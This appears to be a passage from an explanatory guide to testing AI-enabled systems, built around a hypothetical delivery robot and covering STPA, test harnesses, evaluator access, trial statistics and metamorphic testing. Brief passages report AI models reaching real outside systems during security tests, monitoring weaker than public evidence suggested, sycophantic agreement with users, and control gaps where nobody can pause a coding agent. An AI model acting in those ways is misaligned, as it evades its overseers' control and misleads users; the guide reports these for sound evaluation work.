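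Runs at sunset would show that the two vehicles do not behave alike. If they gave the same output for every input, the difference in structure would not matter to a pedestrian, at least until somebody replaced a part. But testers only ever have a sample of inputs, and structural knowledge helps them judge where two systems that agree on the sample are likely to behave differently. Freeman and Wach also hypothesise that structural knowledge reduces the number of samples testers need, but they have not yet tested this.

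Engineers can infer that two systems behave alike if their structures match, but the match must be strict. Matching block diagrams are not enough, because every diagram omits detail. Two vehicles can have identical diagrams but different detector parameters because one company has retrained its detector and the other has not. The theory allows approximate matches if engineers document the permitted deviation. For the vehicle's brakes, that might be a stopping distance within ten centimetres of the tested one.

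*Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation* (Wach, Krometis and colleagues, 2022), an earlier article from the same research group, describes a real pair of this kind. The group placed two drones side by side in view of the same street at the same time. Both used the same detector to identify passing cars, but one had a 5-megapixel camera and the other a 21-megapixel camera. The group judged the two tests nearly equivalent at the mission level and less so at the implementation level. They propose treating success with the cheap drone as evidence about the expensive one.

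The calculation multiplies the frequency of each outcome on the prototype by the final system's success rate in that case, then adds the results. If the prototype detects 90% of cars, and the final drone detects 98% of those and 60% of the cars that the prototype misses, the final drone detects 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 94.2%. These numbers are invented, since the article reports no detection rates. Justifying the 98% and the 60% is difficult and requires structural knowledge. A sharper camera should help with distant cars, but it will help much less if the software shrinks every picture before detection, as the software Freeman and Wach describe does.

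### Linking the descriptions

Five separate documents can easily describe five slightly different vehicles. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software, systems and enterprise* (2022), the international standard for architecture description (number 42010), provides a way to connect them. It defines a concern as something that matters to a stakeholder, a viewpoint as a set of conventions for describing a system with certain concerns in mind, and a view as a part of the description that follows those conventions. A correspondence is a named relationship between elements, which may be in different views.

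Correspondences are the most useful part for testers. The box marked "detector" in the data-flow diagram corresponds to a model file in the configuration list, and that file corresponds to a training run in the record of origin. The team can then set rules that a computer can check, such as that every installed program has a box in the data-flow diagram, every stop command has a network link, and every model file has a training record. If the vehicle carries a program with no box, the testers have found an undocumented function.

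The standard prescribes no method or notation, and it does not explicitly address whether a description is complete or correct. It notes that consistency checks can only partly test this. Five descriptions can agree with one another and all be wrong about the vehicle. Teams may also put off writing the correspondence rules. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for systems of AI agents, declares four viewpoints (conceptual, layered implementation, governance and ethics, and adoption in regulated settings) but leaves the rules for later work.

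Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD*, go from views to tests more directly. They added an AI planner to an existing engineering model of an autonomous ground vehicle and worked out which type of diagram helps with which testing problem:

- Block diagrams show which data enter and leave the AI component, which helps testers choose and prioritise test cases.
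- Activity diagrams separate the steps that the AI performs from the human decisions before and after them.
- Sequence diagrams show the order of messages, and so the likely bottlenecks.
- Parametric diagrams record the limits of the operating conditions, which testers can compare with the training data.

The scheme is plausible and easy to adopt, but Pomales and colleagues had not yet measured how useful testers find it, and they list this as future work.

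### Turning a control diagram into tests

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that the *STPA Handbook* teaches, starts from the idea that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts interact badly. An analyst defines the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and then looks for scenarios that would cause them. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which the following table applies to the delivery vehicle:

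| How the command goes wrong | Planner's "brake" | Operator's "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The tracker has deleted the pedestrian | The operator assumes the vehicle has found the pedestrian |
| Given when it does harm | The vehicle brakes for a shadow with a bus close behind | The vehicle halts on tram tracks |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The position estimate is out of date | The video reaches the control room late |
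| Ended too soon or kept up too long | The planner releases the brakes when a box disappears | The planner moves off before the operator releases the stop |

Each cell is a candidate for a test. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) offers unfinished sentences to help analysts find causes, such as "Controller incorrectly believes X because …". For example, the operator may incorrectly believe that the vehicle has found the pedestrian because the pedestrian is plainly visible on the video.

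The handbook also gives a method for working out what feedback a controller needs. The analyst lists the controller's responsibilities, the information it needs to fulfil them, and the signals that would supply that information. An aircraft's brake unit is responsible for pulsing the brakes in a skid, so it needs information about whether the aircraft is skidding, which wheel-speed sensors can provide. The delivery operator is responsible for stopping the vehicle when the detector misses someone, so the operator must know when this happens, but plain video does not show it. Testers could play operators a recording of a missed pedestrian, with and without the detector's boxes drawn on the picture, and compare how quickly they press stop.

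The timing needs a separate check. If the video arrives half a second late, the operator takes one second to react, and the command takes 0.3 seconds to reach the brakes, a vehicle at 20 km/h travels 10 metres before it starts to slow and needs another 3 to stop. The operator therefore cannot stop it before it reaches a pedestrian who appears 8 metres ahead. An arrow labelled "stop" in a control diagram means only that a mechanism for sending the command exists or will exist. The handbook stresses that the arrow does not imply that anyone will send the command in time or that the recipient will follow it.

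*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a calendar agent with tools for listing events, changing events and sending email. In its example, a user books an appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to a colleague. Each tool works correctly, but their combination causes harm. Starting from the people affected and what they could lose, Doshi and colleagues derived rules that software can enforce, for example that no email may contain data private from its recipient. They then checked a formal model of the agent's possible sequences of actions, up to a fixed length, and quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them. This result applies only to the model and depends on somebody labelling private data correctly.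 They have not yet built the enforcement software for real agents.

The method also applies to organisations. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods on a generic AI company that lets a coding agent work on its own systems. They reconstructed the company's controls from public documents. Four control actions, including the authority to pause, restrict or reroute the agent's work, had no named person or body to carry them out. The documents named a controller who could expand deployment but none who could reduce it. Evaluating the model alone would not reveal either gap. Carlucci and colleagues note that a real company may have such a controller but not disclose it.

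STPA's definition of loss covers more than physical harm. *E-LENS* (2025), for instance, applies STPA to AI ethics and includes fairness and reputation among the things that can be lost. The evidence for STPA's value in AI testing is still mainly worked examples like these. They show that the method produces specific, checkable findings, but not how many of those findings a good test team would have made without it.

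### Test harnesses

A control diagram shows testers which situations to create, but they also need to connect what the detector did in each situation with what the rest of the vehicle was doing. Cody, in *Enabling SE for AI with Test and Evaluation Harnesses for Learning Systems*, proposes a test harness to do this. (This is different from an agent's harness, the software around its model.) The test harness uses information about the state of the learned component, its subsystem, the whole system and the environment to produce evaluations. Cody argues that a test on held-out data can check whether a learning algorithm works as intended, but does not show that the resulting model will perform well across the expected operating conditions.

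On the delivery vehicle, a harness would store each picture together with the vehicle's speed, the pedestrian's distance, the tracker's memory, the processor load and the strength of the video link. Suppose people marked 1,000 pedestrians in the pictures and the detector missed 50, a detection rate of 95%. Testers could use the stored data to sort the 50 misses by the conditions in which they happened. Perhaps 41 of the missed pedestrians were more than 30 metres away, and the detector found them in the next picture. The other nine were within 10 metres, and seven of those were missed while the video link was weak. This pattern, which labelled photographs alone could not reveal, would give testers a reason to examine the shared processor.

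A harness can only sort by the variables someone chose to record. Without the configuration list, nobody would think to log the strength of the video link, so harnesses depend on the descriptions. Cody notes that harnesses still lack standard reference designs.

In *On Extending the Automatic Test Markup Language (ATML) for Machine Learning*, Cody, Li and Beling (2024) adapted a standard format for recording electronics tests. The format has separate records for the test, the unit under test, the test configuration and the test station, so a later reader can tell exactly which combination produced a result. It had no built-in way to refer to a dataset, so they added an identifier for one. Based on sample records they wrote for several kinds of test, they concluded that machine learning may need only minor extensions to the format.

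### Checking a description against the running system

Engineers have good reasons to distrust diagrams. Someone may change the vehicle without updating the drawing. A drawing made early in a project describes what the designers intended, which may differ from what the technicians built. Diagrams also take a lot of work to produce. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls methods such as STPA rigorous but labour-intensive. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), participants helped to map a system built around an algorithm. The researchers asked them only to draw the control structure because the full method was too complex.

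Teams can limit the work by starting small. According to the *STPA Handbook*, an analyst can begin with one controller, one control action and one controlled process, and should usually group hazards if the list grows beyond seven to ten. Language models can also draft parts of the analysis, but this adds another system to check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI-assisted hazard analysis tool and identifies hazards including an unlogged model call and a tampered system description that influences the result.

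According to Carlucci and colleagues, the control structure and the list of hazards may well depend on who does the analysis, even when the source material is the same. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make the analyst's judgements open to inspection. A tester should therefore not treat any one diagram as the complete list of what can go wrong. Having two people draw the control structure separately and then compare their versions is a simple precaution.

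Outdated and idealised drawings are the more serious problem, and the remedy is to treat every line of a description as a statement to test. Carlucci and colleagues sort the requirements of a stated design into evidenced, violated and unknown. Applied to the delivery vehicle, the results might look like this:

| Statement in the description | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle drives only between 7:00 and 22:00 | Compare with a month of trip logs | Violated: 14 later trips |
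| The tracker receives boxes five times a second | Count the messages in the logs | Violated where the signal is weak |
| The installed detector is version 7 | Compute the model file's checksum | Evidenced |
| The operator's stop goes directly to the brake controller | Halt the planner's computer on a closed track and press stop | Violated: the vehicle keeps rolling |
| Labellers skipped people who were less than half visible | Inspect a sample of labelled pictures | Unknown: the contractor has not supplied them |

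Logs are better at revealing undocumented connections than at confirming that none exist. A logged message from the route-planning server to the brake controller shows that the two are linked, even if the diagram omits the link. If no such message appears, the link may still exist but have gone unused that month, or the software may not log it. Emergency functions are designed to run rarely, so testers have to trigger them deliberately, as in the check with the planner's computer. Connections are even harder to identify for agents with tools, because some form only while the agents run.

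Each description should include the date and software version of its last check. Automatic checks, such as checksums and message counts, can run with every release. The stop button needs a new track test whenever anything between the operator and the brakes changes. When a check fails, the team has to find out whether the diagram or the vehicle is wrong. If the designers intended the stop signal to go directly to the brakes and the technicians routed it through the planner's computer, correcting the diagram would make it accurate but leave the vehicle dangerous.

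## Deciding how much inside access is needed

One check of the delivery vehicle's descriptions ended in "unknown" because the labelling contractor had not supplied its pictures. Evaluators often need information held by someone else, who would have to spend time or money or reveal a trade secret to provide it. They have to decide which information is worth pressing for and what to conclude without the rest.

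### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What testers can learn about the delivery vehicle | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | How often it stops in the situations they try | A track, dummies and many runs |
| Logs | Which part succeeded or failed in each run | Recording equipment, storage, the privacy of people on film |
| Design documents and code | Which untried situations could cause trouble, such as four missed pictures in a row | Confidentiality agreements, engineers' time |
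| Model internals | Which small changes to a picture make the detector lose a pedestrian | A licence, a secure computer, specialist staff |
| Training data and labelling instructions | Which pedestrians the detector rarely saw, and whether any test pictures were also in the training set | Rights from whoever owns the pictures, privacy law |

A company can grant these kinds of access in any order. It might share its labelling instructions but not the network's parameters, or publish the parameters but withhold the training pictures.

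Logs are often the first thing to ask for. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends that testers instrument a system so that they can tell whether a good outcome came from a good decision or luck. In the 40 track runs, the vehicle stopped 38 times. Suppose the logs show that in five of those stops the detector never found the dummy, and the vehicle braked for a litter bin behind it. Without the bin, the vehicle would have stopped in only 33 runs. A failure can also be bad luck. If the trolley released the dummy late in one of the two failed runs, only 2 metres ahead of a vehicle that needs 3 metres to stop, no detector could have prevented the collision.

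Recording data inside a system takes storage and processor time. At five pictures a second and one megabyte per picture, a vehicle that drives 15 hours a day records 270 gigabytes daily. If the recording program runs on the processor that the detector already shares with the video software, it may slow the detector and cause misses that would not happen in ordinary service. A separate recorder avoids this, but somebody has to buy and install it.

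Access to a neural network's parameters helps less with understanding than access to ordinary code does. With the parameters, a tester can calculate which small change to a picture lowers the pedestrian score most, instead of trying changes at random. But the tester will probably learn more about the vehicle from an hour with the tracker's code than from an hour with the detector's parameters.

Missing records of earlier tests can also make more testing necessary. Freeman and Wach built their drone experiments on YOLO, a widely used object detector, without knowing the conditions of its earlier tests. They could not tell how far those tests applied to their own mission, so they had to run more.

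Contracts usually determine what testers can see, and a buyer has the most bargaining power before signing one. This is a practical reason to follow the guidebook's advice to involve test teams from the beginning of development. A team that joins after the vehicle is finished may find that the contract doesn't include the right to read the vehicle's logs.

### Does access reduce the number of trials?

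Suppose a city wants to be 95% confident that the vehicle fails to stop for fewer than 1% of dummies, and its testers have black-box access only. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers need enough clean runs that a vehicle with a 1% failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 299

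For a limit of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995 runs. Both numbers apply only if the vehicle never fails. If it fails once, the testers need 473 runs in total to support the 1% claim.

Freeman and Wach hypothesise that testers who know more about a system's structure need fewer samples. Access to the trained model should reduce the number, access to the learning algorithm and training data should reduce it further, and access to system models and other engineering records should reduce it again. A government can therefore pay the developer for rights to data and models or pay for more testing, and the cheapest programme is probably a mixture of the two.

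They use Bayesian statistics to turn knowledge into fewer trials. Before testing, the tester writes down a belief about the success rate, called the prior, and then updates it with each result. For tests with two outcomes, the usual prior is a beta distribution, B(α, β). The tester chooses a guess p₀ for the success rate and a weight N₀, which is roughly the number of trials the guess is worth, and sets:

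- α = p₀N₀
- β = N₀ − α

After s successes and f failures, the belief becomes B(α + s, β + f).

A tester with no prior knowledge can start from the prior B(1, 1), under which every success rate is equally likely. After n clean runs, the probability that the failure rate exceeds 1% is 0.99ⁿ⁺¹, which falls below 5% at 298 runs. If the tester already has knowledge equivalent to 100 clean runs, perhaps from an earlier vehicle with the same brakes and tracker, the prior is B(101, 1), the probability becomes 0.99ⁿ⁺¹⁰¹, and 198 clean runs are enough.

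The formula reduces the required number of runs by the same amount whether or not the knowledge applies to this vehicle. A vehicle that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 298 runs without a failure, but a 14% chance of getting through 198. If the earlier vehicle is irrelevant, the testers have nearly tripled the risk of passing a vehicle at the limit while still reporting 95% confidence. To reduce this risk, they could count the old runs at half weight, which raises the requirement to 248 runs. Choosing between full weight, half weight and none requires structural knowledge, because somebody has to judge whether the differences between the two vehicles affect stopping.

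The effect of a mistaken prior shrinks as results accumulate. Freeman and Wach illustrate this with a guess of 40% for a success rate that is really 70%, where the estimate gradually approaches the true value. The more weight the prior has, the more slowly this happens. After 70 successes in 100 tests, a prior worth 20 trials gives an estimate of 65%, while a prior worth 100 trials gives 55%.

Their pilot set up this method but did not measure the saving. In one scenario, a detector sorted the players in an internet video of a soccer match into two teams, which stood for friends and enemies. A blurred copy of the video stood in for footage from a cheaper camera. In the second scenario, drones tracked vehicles, with small vehicles as friends and large ones as enemies. Neither scenario compared testers with different levels of access. Freeman and Wach leave that experiment to future work, in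 which they would vary the testers' knowledge and the system's complexity and find the minimum adequate amount of testing for each combination.

This kind of saving also appears to matter less as the limit gets stricter, which is when testers need it most. Knowledge equivalent to 100 runs removes a third of the runs needed for the 1% limit, but only about 3% of the 2,994 needed for the 0.1% limit. For a limit of one accident in 100 million hours, it would make no noticeable difference unless the earlier evidence were on a similar scale.

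Access helps much more with finding faults than with bounding how often they occur. Suppose that once in every 1,000 encounters, the detector misses a pedestrian four times in a row, causing the tracker to drop her. Testers who only count how often the vehicle stops need 2,995 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Someone who has read the tracker's code can run the test with four deleted boxes the same afternoon. That test does not show how often the fault will occur on real streets, so the testers still have to count runs of misses in the logs. But engineers can repair the fault without knowing its frequency.

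The value of access depends on how often the testers can use what they learn from it. If a track run costs 200 euros, knowledge that lets them skip 100 runs is worth up to 20,000 euros. The company installs a new detector every three months, so the same knowledge might save 80,000 euros a year. However, anything the testers learned from the old detector's parameters may no longer apply after retraining.

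### Judging a fleet by its record

Waymo's robotaxis, which operate in several American cities, provide the best argument for evaluating a system without looking inside it at all. Company researchers led by Kristofer Kusano counted the crashes in the 56.7 million miles the cars had driven without a human driver by January 2025, and compared them with benchmarks for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury or worse. By September 2025 the company's published total had reached 127 million miles.

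People can find these numbers persuasive without understanding the cars' sensors or software. The numbers measure what the public cares about, on real streets with real pedestrians. A crash count also includes failures that no engineer thought of, if they hurt somebody, whereas a tester with inside access may be misled by an idealised diagram. If the delivery company had a record like this, a city could reasonably give it more weight than design documents.

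Even these statistics need some cooperation from the developer. US regulators collect and publish crash reports, but the mileage comes from Waymo's own records, and without it nobody can calculate a crash rate to compare with that of human drivers. The comparison also depends on good figures for human drivers, who often do not report minor collisions.

The record is also less informative about the rarest outcomes. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the same zero-failure arithmetic, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below that average. That is about twice the distance Waymo had reported by September 2025.

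A fleet's average crash rate combines results from every software version included in the data. Suppose a fleet has one serious crash per 20 million miles, and a new release doubles the rate. In its first two million miles, the release would have 0.2 serious crashes on average, with an 82% chance of having none. The fleet's overall record would still look excellent. Someone who knew that the release changed how the cars predict cyclists' movements would at least know to check near misses with cyclists first.

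New cities raise a similar difficulty. Results from Phoenix and Los Angeles cannot establish how a car will behave in heavy snow, because the cars there have driven in hardly any. How well those results predict performance in snow depends on facts about the cars that crash statistics don't include, such as whether the laser sensors work through snowfall and whether the software needs to see lane markings.

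A delivery company with ten vehicles, each averaging 15 km/h for 15 hours a day, would need about 111 years to drive its first 56.7 million miles. Until then, its testers have to learn more from each kilometre, and logs and design documents are the obvious way to do so.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outcome statistics are of little use in evaluating frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) for risks of very large harm, because such harm has not happened yet. During 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed these risks at Anthropic with several levels of access.

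METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, working mainly from documents. Anthropic supplied passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and written answers to questions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low.

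In October, METR's team had only the internal version of a later report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the danger that models would pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

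This is one of the clearest examples of what access can add, because the same people could compare public and private evidence on the same question. The withheld examples did not overturn the verdict of low risk, but they do affect how long anyone should rely on it, since weak monitoring matters more as models become more capable.

For its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had far more access, including a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The three reviews covered different questions and models, so comparing them cannot show how much each additional level of access contributed.

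A request for access can be useful before the evaluator has read anything. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models reached real outside systems during security tests, and had found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which the company reviewed using its own model, Claude. The company found no other case of similar or worse severity.

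An evaluator with access to logs does not necessarily know what is in them. Reading the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 77 working years. The evaluator therefore has to rely on a model for most of the reading, and must then ask how often that model misses something.

### What evaluators may publish

The terms of access determine how much of an evaluation outsiders can check. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, although Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after its comments. That same month, Anthropic announced different terms for six METR staff in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They received company laptops, office space and internal tools, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic gave up its veto but can require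 redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

The first large assessment to follow had looser limits on redaction. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

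These redactions mean readers must rely on METR's judgement. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they cannot see it. Readers are still better off than with only the company's account, because METR has examined the evidence and can disclose that some of it was redacted.

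OpenAI announced a similar scheme in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay may matter as much as a redaction if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for office space and access to documents, but bank examiners have legal authority to be on site, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by agreement. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Access alone does not make someone a good evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)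 quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

### Choosing what to ask for

An evaluator rarely gets access to everything, so it helps to ask whether anything they might plausibly learn from each item would change the next test or the verdict. For the delivery vehicle, the labelling instructions are a few pages long and could show that the 95% recall leaves out half-hidden pedestrians. The detector's parameters would be much harder to obtain, and would matter if the city feared that somebody might tamper with road signs or clothing to fool the camera. They would matter much less if the city only wanted to know how well the detector works in rain.

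How much inside access the testers need also depends on the required failure rate. If the city would accept a 1% failure rate on the track, 299 runs without a failure would be enough, which might take two weeks, and the testers wouldn't need inside access. To assess accidents that happen once in millions of hours, the testers also need the code, the logs and the records of earlier versions. If the company refuses to supply these, the evaluator should limit the claim to the vehicle version and conditions tested, and state beside it which evidence is missing.

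## Testing the learned component

A team can test the detector with only the model file, a computer and a set of street pictures. The team uses what it knows about the rest of the vehicle to decide which pictures to include, which errors to count and how good the results have to be.

### Deriving the detector's requirements from the vehicle's

Testers can calculate how many times in a row the detector can safely miss a pedestrian from the vehicle's speed and stopping distance. The threshold of 95% recall is a round number chosen without that calculation. At its top speed of 25 km/h, the vehicle travels 1.4 metres between pictures and needs 5 metres to brake to a stop. If a pedestrian steps into its path just after the camera has taken a picture, the vehicle travels 1.4 metres before the next picture and another 1.4 while the detector processes it. Including braking, it needs about 7.8 metres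 if the detector finds the pedestrian in that picture, plus 1.4 metres for every miss. If the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the detector can therefore miss three times in a row and the vehicle can still stop in time. At 8 metres, the detector has to find the pedestrian in the first picture, and at 6 metres, no detector of this speed could prevent a collision.

A recall requirement should therefore depend on distance, and false alarms need a separate limit. The detector processes 18,000 pictures an hour. If 0.1% of them produced a false box in the vehicle's path and the planner braked each time, the vehicle would brake unnecessarily 18 times an hour, sometimes when a bus is close behind it.

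Processing time needs a limit too. When the video software slows the detector to two pictures a second, waiting for a picture and processing it can take a second, during which the vehicle travels 6.9 metres. A single missed detection would then leave too little distance to stop, even for a pedestrian 12 metres ahead. Lewis and colleagues link failures in integration and operation to teams that test accuracy but neglect requirements such as speed and use of computing resources. They add that many organisations never tell the model's developers what the system requires.

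*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes the same gap in automated driving. Companies state safety requirements for the whole car and performance requirements for the perception component, but lack an argument connecting the two. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives an example of a requirement that connects them: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The guidance lets engineers set less demanding requirements for a learned component if another part or a person can compensate for its errors. The delivery vehicle's operator can't compensate for much, because at top speed the vehicle travels 12.5 metres before the operator's command reaches the brakes.

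Developers also decide on requirements when they choose between candidate networks. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built a pedestrian braking system in a simulator and published the complete safety argument for its learned component. One of their main lessons was that the whole team has to agree on the formula for ranking candidate networks, because it contains essential trade-offs. If the delivery company's formula counts a miss and a false alarm equally, the company may select a network that rarely brakes for shadows but too often misses children.

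A badly derived requirement usually goes unnoticed during component testing because the detector passes. The problem shows up when someone asks how a drop in recall from 95% to 94% would affect the vehicle and nobody can answer.

### Checking the test pictures

The requirements also determine which conditions the test pictures must include. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses an automated braking system as its example and lists pedestrian size, clothing, lighting and weather as variations that can make such a system violate its safety requirements. Testers can add conditions from the delivery vehicle's routes and hours, such as groups of children outside a school.

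The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to show that their data are both representative of operation and complete, meaning that they include the relevant combinations of conditions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose a way to measure the first property. For each condition, the developer writes down a target distribution P, preferably from real-world records. If there are none, the developer uses simulations, then physical assumptions and finally expert judgement. The developer then compares P with the distribution Q in the data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

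D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. For the delivery vehicle, the shares of pedestrians by light might be:

| Light | Share on the routes (P) | Share in the test set (Q) | Detector's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 60% | 85% | 97% |
| Dusk | 15% | 5% | 93% |
| Night | 25% | 10% | 88% |

D is 0.18 in this example. Stefani and colleagues call values between 0.15 and 0.30 moderate and recommend collecting more data where the gaps are, though they present these ranges as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits. The detector's recall is just under 96% on the test set but just over 94% when testers weight the three results by each condition's share of the routes. It therefore passes a 95% threshold only because most of the test pictures show daylight.

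Stefani and colleagues also tried the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, and found it unsuitable for large datasets. With enough data, the test rejects datasets over differences too small to matter in practice. For example, a million pictures with 60.2% in daylight would fail against a target of 60%.

Their method checks one condition at a time, so a test set could pass with the right share of night pictures and the right share of rainy pictures but none of rain at night. They check combinations separately, once the proportions are right, because adding pictures to correct the proportions also changes which combinations are present.

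Even a perfectly representative test set can hide poor results for a small group. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) describes a classifier that performed acceptably on a random test set but could do badly on minority groups. Adding data for those groups improved its results. To measure both group and average performance, testers can collect extra pictures of rare cases, report the results for each group, and use the route proportions only to calculate the average.

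Test pictures also have to be new to the detector. The guidance that Borg and colleagues followed requires that they have had no influence on training. Keeping the files in separate folders is not enough to ensure this. The vehicle's camera takes five pictures a second, so a pedestrian in view for six seconds appears in 30 nearly identical pictures. If developers assign pictures to the training and test sets at random, almost every test picture will have a close copy in the training set. They can avoid this by assigning whole streets or whole days to a single set. The test set can also influence the detector if developers test every adjustment on it and keep the ones that raise the score.

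Simulated pictures make it easy to fill gaps, but Borg and colleagues found that using a simulator particularly limits the value of negative examples, scenes where the detector should find nobody. A simulator produces only the litter bins, shadows and other details that someone has modelled.

Mistakes in the test data show up as a drop in recall when the detector runs on new street images. If weighting the results correctly by light and weather removes the drop, the test data had the wrong proportions of those conditions. If recall is also lower within each condition, a likely cause is overlap between the test and training data.

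### Judging outputs without labels

People can draw boxes on 10,000 pictures, but not on the 2.7 million that ten delivery vehicles would take each day. Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, lets testers use unlabelled pictures. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that a tester may not know the right output for an input, but often knows how the output should change when the input changes in a particular way. A rule describing such a change is called a metamorphic relation.

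One such relation for the detector uses mirror images. The tester takes an unlabelled picture 1,920 pixels wide, in which the detector has put a box between pixels 400 and 460 from the left, then flips it horizontally and runs the detector again. The new box should lie between pixels 1,460 and 1,520. If the detector puts it between 1,463 and 1,521, a rule requiring an exact match would count this as a failure. *MultiTest* (2024), which applies a similar relation to detectors by inserting objects into recorded scenes, warns that such strictness produces many false alarms. A better rule divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the boxes have the same height, the ratio here is 57/61, or 93%, well above a 50% threshold. If the detector finds nobody in the flipped picture, the relation fails, and at least one of the two outputs must be wrong.

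The tester still has to look at the picture to learn which one. The method also can't reveal a pedestrian whom the detector misses in both versions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress that a model that passes every relation may still have faults, and that choosing good relations requires domain knowledge. For example, mirroring is safe for testing a pedestrian detector but would be wrong for a detector that reads road signs.

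Relations that always hold are harder to write for language tasks. Terragni's group collected 191 relations from 1,024 papers. One is that paraphrasing a question should not change the answer. The group implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, including GPT-4. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The group examined 937 failures by hand and judged about 62% to be genuine. In the others, the paraphrase might have changed the meaning, or the model might have given two acceptable answers in different words. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the group's testing tool, reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Testers should therefore check a sample of failures for each relation before counting the rest, because a relation that fails often, but mostly on outputs that people consider correct, is a mistake in the test.

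Testers can also write inputs whose correct answer they know in advance. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025) suggests this for language models that answer questions from a fixed collection of documents. If the collection contains nothing on a topic, the right response is "I don't know", and any confident answer is an error. O'Brien also recommends prompts containing a false claim that the model should contradict, because training on human feedback tends to make models agree with their users.

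Somebody has to grade each open-ended output, such as a chatbot's explanation of a refund. O'Brien proposes a jury of people who know the field. The first check on human graders is to have two of them grade the same answers independently. If each accepts 90% of the answers, they would agree on 82% by chance, so 85% agreement would mean the grading instructions are too vague.

Developers often use a second language model as the grader because it is cheaper, but that grader is also a learned component and needs its own test. Testers can have people grade a sample and calculate how often the model accepts good answers (g) and how often it accepts bad ones (b). If the model accepts a share r of all answers, the true share of good answers is:

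p = (r − b) / (g − b)

Suppose the grading model accepts 98% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, and gives the chatbot a score of 90%. The chatbot's true accuracy is about 86%. The grading model would also understate differences between chatbots. If one were right 90% of the time and another 80%, their scores would be 92% and 86%.

Overall agreement with people is a poor measure of such a grader. If 90% of the answers are good, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. The sample also needs enough bad answers. Among 200 random answers from this chatbot, only about 28 would be bad, and the estimate of 40% would be uncertain by 18 percentage points either way. Testers can write more bad answers themselves, though these may be easier to spot than real ones. If the score changes when testers replace the grader but keep the chatbot's answers the same, that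 is a sign of a faulty grader.

### Choosing a coverage measure

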